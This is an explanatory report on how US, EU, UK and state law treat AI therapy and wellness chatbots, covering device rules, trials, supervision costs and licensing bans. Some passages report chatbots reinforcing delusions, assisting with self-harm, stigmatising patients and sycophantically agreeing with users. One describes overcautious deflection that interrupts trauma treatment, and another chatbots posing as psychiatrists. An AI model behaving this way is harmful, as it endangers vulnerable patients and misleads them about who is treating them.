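One argument for judging chatbots by their output is that patients face the same risk regardless of the terms of service. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* points out that a consumer chatbot can move within minutes from explaining a pathology term to recommending an operation. A rule based only on the chatbot's declared purpose doesn't account for that change.

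The main objection to an output test is that it would cover almost every general chatbot, since anyone can ask one about depression. Its maker would then have to show that it is safe for every illness a user might mention. Weissman, who is open to authorising "generalized" decision support, doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. A chatbot's legal status could also change from one reply to the next. Makers might respond by blocking all health questions, and users would lose good advice, such as how to perform CPR, along with bad.

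Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose an intermediate approach, in which EU law would presume that software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and produces personalised guidance, unless the maker could show otherwise. Alternatively, the EU could add such software to the list of products that the MDR regulates even though they have no medical purpose, or to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

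Appealing to purpose is a much weaker reply to this presumption, because a company decides before launch whether to connect its chatbot to medical records. The presumption would probably cover ChatGPT Health but not ordinary ChatGPT. It also would not cover version D, which needs no medical records to conduct something very like therapy.

Treating predictable output as evidence of purpose makes more sense for version D. Suppose the company's own tests show that the chatbot regularly takes users with depression through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. If the company keeps selling it unchanged, its claim to offer only stress support is hard to believe. Weissman notes that developers already constrain models to prevent copyright infringement and dangerous instructions, so a company can at least try to limit therapy too. The FDA's test of objective intent leaves more room for this argument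 than EU law does.

### The FDA's wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January, covers products that present a low risk and that their makers intend only for general wellness. It accepts two kinds of claim:

- **Claims that mention no disease**, such as promoting relaxation, managing stress or improving sleep.
- **Claims about living with a disease**, if they concern a healthy lifestyle. The company must say that the healthy choice "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it, and the link must be generally accepted.

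The policy covers, for example, software that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety", but it does not cover claims that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

Software has a firmer legal basis for general wellness claims than for claims that mention a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from the device definition, as long as it is unrelated to treating or diagnosing disease. Non-software products with the same purpose depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The FDA describes an app that plays music to "manage stress" as "not a device function", but it does not use that phrase for an app that reminds people to avoid the sun and mentions skin cancer. Software with disease-related claims may therefore also depend on discretion.

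It is debatable whether a therapy-like chatbot is low-risk. The FDA's examples of higher risk are physical, such as lasers, implants and sunlamps. But the agency also tells companies to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate digital treatments for psychiatric conditions. Moen lists Motivista, a prescription program for symptoms of schizophrenia that the FDA cleared in July 2026. The maker of version D would argue that a stress chatbot is a different type of product.

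The chatbot's maker could also argue that the risk doesn't matter, because Congress's exclusion for wellness software contains no risk test. The FDA's better argument is that the exclusion covers only software "unrelated" to treatment. A chatbot that responds to signs of depression by delivering therapy is related to treatment, even if its advertising mentions only stress.

The 2026 text adds a list of features that disqualify a product if they appear in its advertising, interface or functions, including treatment guidance, references to specific diseases, and prompts that recommend specific clinical action. Read literally, the rule against naming diseases contradicts the FDA's own example about anxiety. The list follows a passage about wearable sensors, so the agency may have meant it to apply only to those sensors, but the wording is general.

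This could discourage the company from letting version D be frank with its users. A wellness product may say that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it may not name a condition or call a result abnormal. "You might want to talk to a doctor" is therefore safer for the company than "this sounds like depression", although the latter may be more useful. The guidance does not discuss what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide. It would be perverse to treat a crisis-line referral as a disqualifying clinical prompt, and it would help if the FDA ruled that out.

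### The separate policy for mental health apps

Some apps can name a psychiatric condition without FDA review. The "Skill of the Day" app, for example, falls under the FDA's enforcement discretion for low-risk device software.

If version D sent everyone a breathing exercise from a fixed library, it could probably qualify for this policy even if its advertising mentioned depression. It is much less likely to qualify if a language model writes a new reply to each user. The FDA's doubts about a herb-and-drug checker rebuilt with generative AI apply here too. A company that adds a language model to a coping-skills app may therefore lose the FDA's leniency.

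### The UK's two questions

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has written the most detailed guidance on this boundary, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, issued in 2025 and updated in July 2026. Under this guidance, software is a device only if it has a medical purpose and enough functionality.

The second question, on functionality, excludes simple products. Ten modules of fixed text and video about depression count as low functionality, much like a digital book, so they are not a device even if they have a medical purpose. An AI coach, companion or therapist counts as high functionality, as does a sign-in process conducted by a generative chatbot. Whether version D is a device therefore depends only on its purpose.

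The MHRA finds a medical purpose if a product targets symptoms that are diagnosable or clinically relevant. The maker doesn't have to name a disorder. "Low mood" is enough if the product appears to include people whose low mood would count as depression. The agency looks for signs of this:

- Labelling, websites, social media or adverts point towards clinical use.
- The product includes a standard questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, and people can continue whatever their score.
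- The National Health Service uses or recommends it.

In one example, a company promises only better well-being on its website but suggests on social media that its app reduces the risk of depression, or primary care staff regularly recommend the app for moderate depression. The MHRA says the company can either have the app regulated as a device, or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that professionals do not recommend the app and nobody uses it for a medical purpose.

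This goes further than the American approach, because the maker has to monitor how other people use its product and respond. It is unclear how a company could stop a family doctor from recommending a free app. The UK is also stricter about products for people who are already ill. It treats "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" as a medical purpose, while the FDA accepts software that teaches relaxation skills and "may help living well with migraine headaches".

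Once a product is a device, though, it may face lighter requirements in Great Britain than in the EU. Great Britain still uses the older European classification rules, under which software that treats without diagnosing may fall into class I. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, under which almost all such software is at least class IIa. The MHRA warns that many app stores do not separate the two markets, so an app sold through them has to satisfy both sets of rules.

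### Moving version D's claims

The table shows how the status of version D changes with its advertising. It assumes that the rest of the marketing matches the claim.

| Claim | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reduces everyday stress" | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device if limited to sub-clinical stress |
| "Teaches relaxation, which as part of a healthy lifestyle may help you live well with anxiety" | Probably within the wellness policy | Uncertain | Device if users may have clinical anxiety |
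| "Helps with anxiety" | Probably a device | Device if it means a disorder | Device unless clearly limited to sub-clinical anxiety |
| "Treats depression" | Device | Device | Device |

The claim "helps with anxiety" is hard to classify because anxiety is both an everyday feeling and the name of a group of disorders. In the United States, the claim lacks the lifestyle wording that the FDA requires for a claim about a chronic condition. A company could argue that it means nerves before an exam, which would be plausible if its adverts showed students rather than people having panic attacks.

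The second row requires more than the right wording. The FDA accepts coaching in breathing and relaxation as a healthy activity, but a chatbot that gets users to challenge their fearful thoughts is closer to providing psychotherapy. If version D does this, adding "as part of a healthy lifestyle" to the advert probably won't bring it within the policy.

Even the first row carries some regulatory risk, because version D has the same code as version C. If it still gives users a weekly depression questionnaire, the FDA could point to a function with diagnostic thresholds, and the MHRA would ask whether people with high scores can continue. The company could remove the questionnaire, which would reduce safety as it would in version C, or it could stop high scorers from continuing and direct them to care. Stopping them fits the stated purpose better but turns away the users who most need support,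 some of whom may not seek it elsewhere.

### Enforcement

The FDA seems to have taken no public enforcement action against a mental health chatbot by December 2026. Its advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, but Moen had found no resulting guidance or second meeting by late September 2026.

European enforcement also looks weak. Freyer and colleagues listed 16 health applications built on language models, most of which they found through searches in November 2024, and none was authorised as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Some may not have needed authorisation, since the list includes a tool for writing clinical notes. But the blood-pressure app with the AI Doctor had repeatedly been among the 50 most popular free health apps in the five largest EU countries. The researchers blame app stores as well as regulators, because the stores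 have their own legal duty to stop distributing unsafe medical apps.

In the UK, the MHRA has added incidents involving AI therapy chatbots to its examples of what device makers may have to report. This helps only when a maker accepts that its product is a device. For other makers, the cheapest way to comply is often to delete a medical claim without changing the chatbot.

Legal action in the United States has relied on laws other than medical-device law. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users can talk to invented characters, over bots that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). A private lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). Both cases concern unlicensed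 practice, so the chatbot's conduct matters more directly than it would in a device case.

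## What evidence and supervision would an AI therapy device need?

To sell version C, the therapy chatbot, as a treatment in the United States, a company would probably need a randomised trial in people with depression. The trial would need the same supervision as the product on sale. In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, staff read every message, which would be expensive for a product with thousands of users.

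### The existing category

The FDA already has a class II category for software that delivers psychological treatment, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders" (21 CFR 882.5801). Innolitics' *Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device For Depressive Disorders* reproduces the definition, which covers prescription-only software that provides behavioural therapy for a specific condition "as an adjunct to clinician supervised outpatient treatment". A clinician therefore prescribes the software and supervises the patient's treatment.

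The special controls require clinical data, software testing with a hazard analysis, and labelling. The clinical data must describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and validate that model as delivered by the device. According to FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, the labelling must warn that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication. Labelling for physicians must also summarise the clinical testing.

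Rejoyn, a smartphone app with exercises and short lessons, is one product the FDA has authorised. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation by an FDA official, lists its use as treating symptoms of major depression in people who take an antidepressant. The company wrote the lessons in advance, so the FDA could examine what patients would see.

Version C does not fit this category well. If the company sells it as a patient's only treatment, the required warning contradicts that claim. If it is sold as an adjunct, the company could try to use Rejoyn as a predicate, but the generated conversation makes a De Novo request more likely. The FDA could then write new special controls.

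### What generated text changes

For the existing category, the FDA identified three risks: ineffective treatment that lets the condition worsen, software failure that delays access, and mistakes in using the device. A scripted lesson can fail in all these ways, but it cannot agree with a patient's delusion. Scott lists further hazards for generative therapy:

- The device misses a crisis or responds badly to it.
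- It mistakes the symptoms of a physical illness for a mental health problem.
- It gives wrong or inadequate therapy, or does not notice that the patient is getting worse.

The slides suggest a crisis escalation plan and an automatic emergency detector for the first hazard. For the other two, the risk-control column contains only a question mark.

Generated text also makes the therapy harder to validate, because version C's model may never repeat the replies tested in a trial, whereas Rejoyn gives later patients the same lessons that were tested.

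### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical product much like version C. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot built on a language model, which the patient uses alone at home. The device is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. It is explicitly "standalone", which would put it outside the existing category.

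The committee thought such a device could give people earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. Its advice on evidence and safeguards comes from that summary and from the minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025):

- **Trials.** Companies should use stronger comparators than a waiting list and exclude as few patients as possible. They should measure how well people function as well as their depression scores. Evaluation should proceed in steps, starting with clinician oversight.
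- **Suicide risk.** Trials should report how often the device misses a safety event. Patients need a plan, agreed with their clinician beforehand, for what to do if symptoms escalate. The app could include a single-tap button for reaching help.
- **The clinician's role.** A clinician should examine the patient before prescribing, partly to look for causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition. Information about the patient's use of the device should go back to the prescriber.
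- **Labelling.** Users should know that they are talking to an AI system, what it is for, how the company tested it and where to turn in a crisis. The label should also warn against overuse. Several members thought it would help to include information about the underlying model.
- **Monitoring after release.** The company should watch for changes in performance and signs of overuse, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. It should also prevent the product from drifting into uses that nobody has tested.

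The FDA then asked about three expansions: selling the device without a prescription to people diagnosed with depression, letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and letting it do the same for several conditions related to sadness. The committee thought all three were much riskier than the prescription version, and that the third was the riskiest. It would consider the first only for mild depression, with a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. For the second, it wanted extensive trial data and close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses.

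For patients aged 21 and under, members wanted large trials run by specialists, designs suited to each stage of development, and continuous clinician oversight even when the device is prescribed. They were strongly uncomfortable with young people using such a device on their own or without a prescription. But many young people already use unregulated chatbots. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office.

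Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether AI therapy devices should require a prescription. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who helped develop a therapy chatbot called Therabot, warned against prescription-only rules, partly because so many people already use general chatbots without oversight. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, argued that devices for major depression should not be available over the counter because of the risk of suicide.

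Jacobson's argument is strongest for people who would otherwise use a general chatbot and weaker for those who would otherwise see a doctor, because an authorised device might lead them not to. The committee's exception for mild depression does not fully resolve this, since a patient's mild symptoms may become severe within two months.

### Advice and policy

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a background paper for the meeting, states that it is not guidance and proposes no policy change.

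The FDA's agenda for the 2026 fiscal year includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments. According to Moen, the guidance is on a list of documents "under construction", which has no publication dates. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices is only a request for comments. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes the paper as proposing three kinds of evidence: automated benchmark tests, confirmation with real users in realistic conditions, and monitoring after release.

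The discussion paper also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued against this approach for AI therapy, saying the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

### The Therabot trial

Jacobson and Michael Heinz led the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, published in *NEJM AI* as *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025). They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Users received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using the app for another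 four.

After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group. People used the chatbot for about six hours on average, and almost 75% were receiving no other treatment.

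These percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because they compare users with their own earlier scores. Depression scores fell by about 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points on the waiting list, so people without the chatbot improved about half as much. The difference is still large for six hours of use. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, which can make almost any treatment look better. Jacobson compares the results with those of standard outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial received it.

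Comparison with a waiting list is defensible, because the patient in the FDA's scenario refuses therapy and might otherwise get none. But that patient can also open a free general chatbot, so a company that wants people to pay for version C, or an insurer to cover it, should show that it works better than one.

The trial's supervision matters as much as its comparator. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that software flagged possible crises and that staff also reviewed all messages in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, or about one correction for every eight people in the Therabot group. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with staff who could contact patients and correct its mistakes, and the results do not show what would have happened without them. Heinz himself said that "no generative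 AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

### Newer trials

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding comparison, randomly assigning 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design can separate the benefit of a purpose-built product from that of having any chatbot to talk to. But it was a feasibility trial, and with about 60 people per group it could easily miss a modest difference between the two chatbots.

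A trial without a control group is much harder to interpret. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a model from Slingshot AI. Average symptoms fell substantially within 10 weeks (an effect size of 0.93 for depression, where 0.8 is conventionally large). Yet 57.2% of participants were in a group that did not respond, and some of those who improved might have done so without the model. At the November meeting, Hull described Slingshot's consumer app as a low-risk wellness product. That claim is harder to accept because the company also studies its technology in people with clinical symptoms.

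*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a November 2026 meta-analysis, found a smaller benefit for depression across ten studies (an effect size of 0.40) and essentially none for anxiety across eight. The depression results varied considerably between studies. "AI-based" can also include older chatbots with scripted replies, so the average is only a rough guide to version C.

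Some researchers have measured the quality of the therapy instead of its effect on patients. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, which Innolitics describes, the British company Limbic assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a human therapist, an unmodified language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. On a standard scale of therapist competence, Limbic's version averaged 4.5, higher than both the human therapists and the unmodified models, which averaged 3.2.

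This suggests that the software around a language model can make it behave more like a good therapist. But a patient can receive a well-conducted session and stay depressed, and the study excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm. Engagement is also weak evidence of benefit. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Limbic staff, studied engagement. Bradley Karlin, who described insurers' views at the FDA meeting, warned that generative tools may promote engagement without clinical value.

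### Unsafe and stigmatising replies

Average improvement can hide a few dangerous conversations, so researchers also test chatbots with invented patients. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's committee that language models can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm. In their published tests from 2025, models including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama also showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

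Newer models have since replaced those. The audit by Flathers and colleagues covered some of the newer ones, but measured treatment advice, not stigma or responses to delusions. There seems to be no published test of the models current in December 2026 for stigmatising or unsafe therapy replies. A company should therefore test for the older failures, but cannot use them to estimate how often version C would fail.

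One likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. GAO notes that companies can reduce it by changing a model's instructions and training, but that there is "no universal off switch". A therapist often has to question what a patient believes, so sycophancy that is only irritating in a writing assistant can be harmful in version C.

A company can also make a chatbot too cautious, as *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes. Someone in treatment for trauma may need to describe the event in detail. If the chatbot changes the subject or gives a hotline number whenever the patient becomes distressed, it may avoid a dangerous reply but interrupt the treatment. Safety tests should therefore include conversations in which the right response is to continue.

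### Has any regulator authorised one?

GAO reports that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, and there is no sign that it did so by early December. Two companies advertise an FDA designation for faster review, but that does not guarantee authorisation.

The position in Europe is less clear because many notified bodies issue certificates separately. COCIR found no class III therapy software in April 2026, but a generative product could have a certificate in a lower class. Limbic has class IIa certification in the UK, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, but this does not show that a notified body has certified it for the EU.

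Some American patients can nevertheless receive therapy from a generative AI device with the FDA's knowledge. In August 2026 the agency admitted Limbic's Unpacked to TEMPO, the pilot that spares selected devices some premarket requirements. Unpacked delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also chose SonderMind, whose app supplements therapy or medication.

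The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot for the uses the pilot covers. Innolitics therefore goes too far when it infers that the FDA must have found enough clinical evidence to allow Unpacked on the market.

The pilot requires devices to be for clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and patients to give enhanced consent, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt. Limbic's clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts during calls and can take over. The company also excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. These exclusions reduce the risk, but they mean the pilot will produce little data on the patients who most worried the committee.

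### Four ways to supervise version C

A company could have a clinician approve each message, review conversations afterwards or respond to alerts, or it could only refer patients to a crisis service. There is little direct evidence on what each would cost, so the table uses an invented example.

Suppose 100 patients each have one 20-minute text session a week and send 30 messages in it. Ten of the 3,000 messages express suicidal thoughts. A detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which produces about 39 alerts. A clinician spends ten minutes on each alert and five minutes on each transcript.

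| Supervision | Clinician time per week | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | About 33 hours | Problems that appear only across several sessions; fluent replies that the clinician approves too quickly |
| Review of every session afterwards | About 8 hours | Harm that occurs before the review |
| Alerts to a clinician | About 6.5 hours, plus time on call | Crises that the detector misses; poor therapy that triggers no alert |
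| Crisis referral only | None | Patients who ignore the referral; treatment that isn't working |

**Approval of each message** offers the most control, but it occupies a clinician for the whole session, unless they follow several at once. Patients also can't talk to the chatbot at three in the morning. Clinicians may still miss many faulty messages. In the earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians missed two-thirds of them.

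**Review after the session** lets a clinician read the whole conversation and notice, for example, that the chatbot has spent a month reassuring a patient who needs to face a fear. But the clinician can correct the treatment only at the next session. Therabot's staff shortened this delay by reviewing messages almost immediately, but doing that around the clock is expensive, and many companies would probably prefer to read a sample. If clinicians read a random 10% of sessions, they have a 90% chance of missing any given dangerous conversation.

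**Alerts** focus the clinician's time on urgent cases, but they depend on the detector. Innolitics reports that the detector in Limbic's study had an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of risky messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector with that score could catch 90% of risky messages with 44% of its alarms false, or catch only 56% with 10% of its alarms false. These detectors would perform very differently in a crisis, so the committee's request for false-negative rates is important.

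In the example, 30 of the 39 alerts are false. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's committee that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. A company could reduce the number of alerts by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more crises. Hull and colleagues report that clinicians in their pilot confirmed that the automated safeguards escalated appropriately. But reviewing the conversations that a system flags cannot show how many others it should have flagged.

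**Crisis referral only** is the cheapest option. Therabot included a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, and Crisis Now describes how users in a crisis could also keep talking to the chatbot. A referral that is the only safeguard works only if the person in crisis acts on it. Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings, and the patient in the FDA's scenario had repeatedly refused therapy. A referral also does not help patients who are not in immediate danger but have stopped improving.

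Alerts and later review work best together, because alerts can catch a crisis while it is happening and reviewers can find crises that the detector missed. In the example, using both would take about 15 hours a week, compared with 83 hours if a therapist saw each of the 100 patients for 50 minutes. This combination seems the most reasonable starting point for a prescription version of C.

Even so, companies have a financial reason to supervise less. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the committee that self-guided tools and prescription digital treatments generally save money, while products that combine software with human care increase overall spending. The comparison is imperfect because human care in those products involves more than supervision. A committee member asked how to prevent companies from claiming human oversight with too few staff. Chase Chick,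 whose company uses counsellors to oversee its app, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. The FDA could include a staffing requirement in the special controls for a new device type, and a workload limit would be easier to check than a promise of "appropriate oversight".

### Matching the trial to the product

A trial in which staff read every message does not show that a product sold with only alerts is safe. The company could first run a trial with full review, then randomly assign patients to full review or alerts alone and compare their outcomes. This would follow the committee's advice to proceed in steps. It would also address a suggestion in the FDA's summary that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement.

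Rare harms would still be difficult to measure. If none of 106 users experienced a particular harm, the true rate could be almost 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of people. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users with no cases. A trial of that size would be expensive, so the FDA would probably have to rely partly on monitoring after release. The company would need to follow up with patients who stop using the chatbot, because someone who deteriorates may stop replying.

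The language model may also change after the trial. Limbic tested four models and found that they performed more similarly when used within its software, which suggests that a company can replace a model without losing much quality. However, the study compared ratings of single sessions. Before replacing the model in version C, the company should also repeat its crisis tests and temporarily return to closer review, because a new model could be just as good on average but fail with different patients than the old one did.

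## What do US state laws on AI in therapy add?

Several US states require a licensed human to conduct therapy, which device law does not. In Illinois, a company could not lawfully offer version C, the therapy chatbot, even if the FDA had authorised it.

States can make this rule because they license therapists. That power lets them treat a chatbot that offers therapy much like an unlicensed person who does. A state can also relax its licensing rules, as Utah did in 2026 to let AI renew some prescriptions, including antidepressants.

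### What Illinois allows and forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, contains one rule for everyone and another for licensed therapists. The first bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy includes any service to diagnose, treat or "improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

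Under the second rule, therapists may use AI for two kinds of work, and they remain fully responsible for the results:

- **Administrative support**, such as scheduling, billing and messages that contain no therapeutic advice.
- **Supplementary support**, such as preparing therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress, which a professional must review.

If a therapist records or transcribes a session, they may use AI for supplementary support only after the patient has received a written explanation of the AI's purpose and has consented. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the patient can withdraw consent after giving it.

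A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

1. Make independent therapeutic decisions.
2. Interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress.
3. Generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval.
4. Detect emotions or mental states.

After a hearing, the state's professional regulation department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

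### Versions B, C and D in Illinois

**Version B**, the drafted plan, appears lawful if the therapist reviews and approves each plan. Treatment plans are not among the Act's examples of supplementary support, but the third ban, on unapproved plans, would make little sense if approved plans were unlawful too. The company's design doesn't trigger the consent rule unless someone records or transcribes the session.

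Illinois therefore requires therapists to review the plan, which neither the FDA's criterion 4 nor the EU's Article 14 does. A therapist who approves a plan without reading it breaks the law. But the Act does not define "review" or set a minimum time for it, and an investigator would struggle to prove that a therapist did not read a plan. The ban also falls on the therapist, not on the company that designed the approve button, which adds to the concern about who gets blamed.

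The fourth ban could discourage a useful safety feature. If version B alerts the therapist when a questionnaire indicates suicidal thoughts, it arguably detects a mental state. The company could reply that the software only adds up the patient's answers. That reply would not work for software that infers suicidal thoughts from the therapist's notes, and the Act has no exception for emergencies.

The company cannot lawfully offer **Version C**, because no licensed professional conducts the therapy. A therapist could not use it with clients either. Close supervision, such as crisis alerts and later review, would not solve the problem, because the chatbot would still talk directly to the patient.

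Limbic's Unpacked illustrates the conflict with federal policy. It is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, but Limbic apparently could not offer it in Illinois because an AI voice conducts the therapy, even though clinicians can take over. Read literally, the Act's first rule could even cover Rejoyn, a scripted app that the FDA authorised, because the rule is not limited to AI. Rejoyn's maker might argue that prewritten lessons are a product, not a service.

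**Version D**, the stress-support chatbot, is harder to judge. The company would rely on the self-help exception, but a chatbot that replies to each user is harder to describe as "material" than a book. Relieving stress could also count as improving mental health. The Daily Herald, a local newspaper, reports doubts about whether a disclaimer would satisfy the Act. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces it, said only that he would look at "the letter of the law". His department acts on complaints. Version D could therefore qualify for the FDA's wellness policy and still break Illinois law.

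The Act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not cover a psychiatrist who uses version A. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy to the public at all, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

### Bans, supervision and disclosure

Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025. Nevada's law bars companies from offering chatbots built to deliver mental health care or claiming that a chatbot can provide it. Quartz (2026) reports that the law also covers public schools. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the law gives companies "a defined path" to offer these products.

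More states followed in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The table groups these and other state laws by their main approach.

| Approach | States | What it means for version C |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on therapy without a licensed human | Illinois and Nevada (2025); Colorado, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island (2026) | Unlawful to offer, in Rhode Island from January 2027 |
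| Supervision of clinicians' use | Illinois (2025); Colorado, Rhode Island and California (2026) | Does not permit a chatbot to replace the clinician |
| Disclosure and limits on claims | Utah (2025); Tennessee, Idaho, Nebraska and Washington (2026) | Often possible, depending on what the company claims |

The laws in the last group differ considerably. Tennessee's covers AI that its makers advertise or represent as a qualified mental health professional, so a company might comply by making clear that version C is software. The law is therefore less strict than Becker's list suggests. Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nebraska's law is harder for version C to comply with. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, a chatbot there may not represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health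 care, which is close to what the maker of version C wants to advertise. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Among the bans, Vermont's has the most useful exception. DHInsights reports that it allows mental health services that are part of research approved by an ethics or privacy board. Companies need such research to produce the evidence the FDA wants. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption to that state's law.

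### California's vetoes

California nearly joined the stricter states. Its legislature passed SB 903 with only one vote against it in the final roll calls, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom found the restrictions too broad and objected, for example, to requiring direct professional approval of routine screening decisions.

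Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use decision-support software. The law also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals.

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. The bill would also have limited a defendant's ability to avoid liability by pointing to a clinician's failure to override the software. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards, but his message did not discuss the liability provision. A California therapist using version B therefore still has the right to disagree with a plan, but lacks the bill's added protection if an employer punishes them for it.

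### Access or safety?

Supporters of the bans argue that a therapist notices things a chatbot misses. Joy Alafia, who leads California's association of marriage and family therapists, warned in a statement published by Senator Padilla's office that AI can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or merely validate what a client says. Her members have a commercial interest in requiring human therapists, but earlier models showed some of the same failures in tests. Patients can also complain about a licensed therapist, whom the state can discipline.

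Critics reply that many people cannot see a therapist. Utah's AI office says most of the state's counties are short of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday that millions of people already use these tools and are "not going back".

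The critics' argument is strongest against a ban with no exception for tested and supervised products. Illinois bans version C however good its trial results are, but people can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot whose maker never calls it therapy. A ban can therefore remove the product with the most evidence and leave the others available. The loss to patients is limited for now because the FDA has not authorised any generative therapy chatbot. A state could reduce the future loss by exempting authorised devices supervised by enough clinicians, while still forbidding companies from advertising untested chatbots as therapy.

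### Utah's prescription trials

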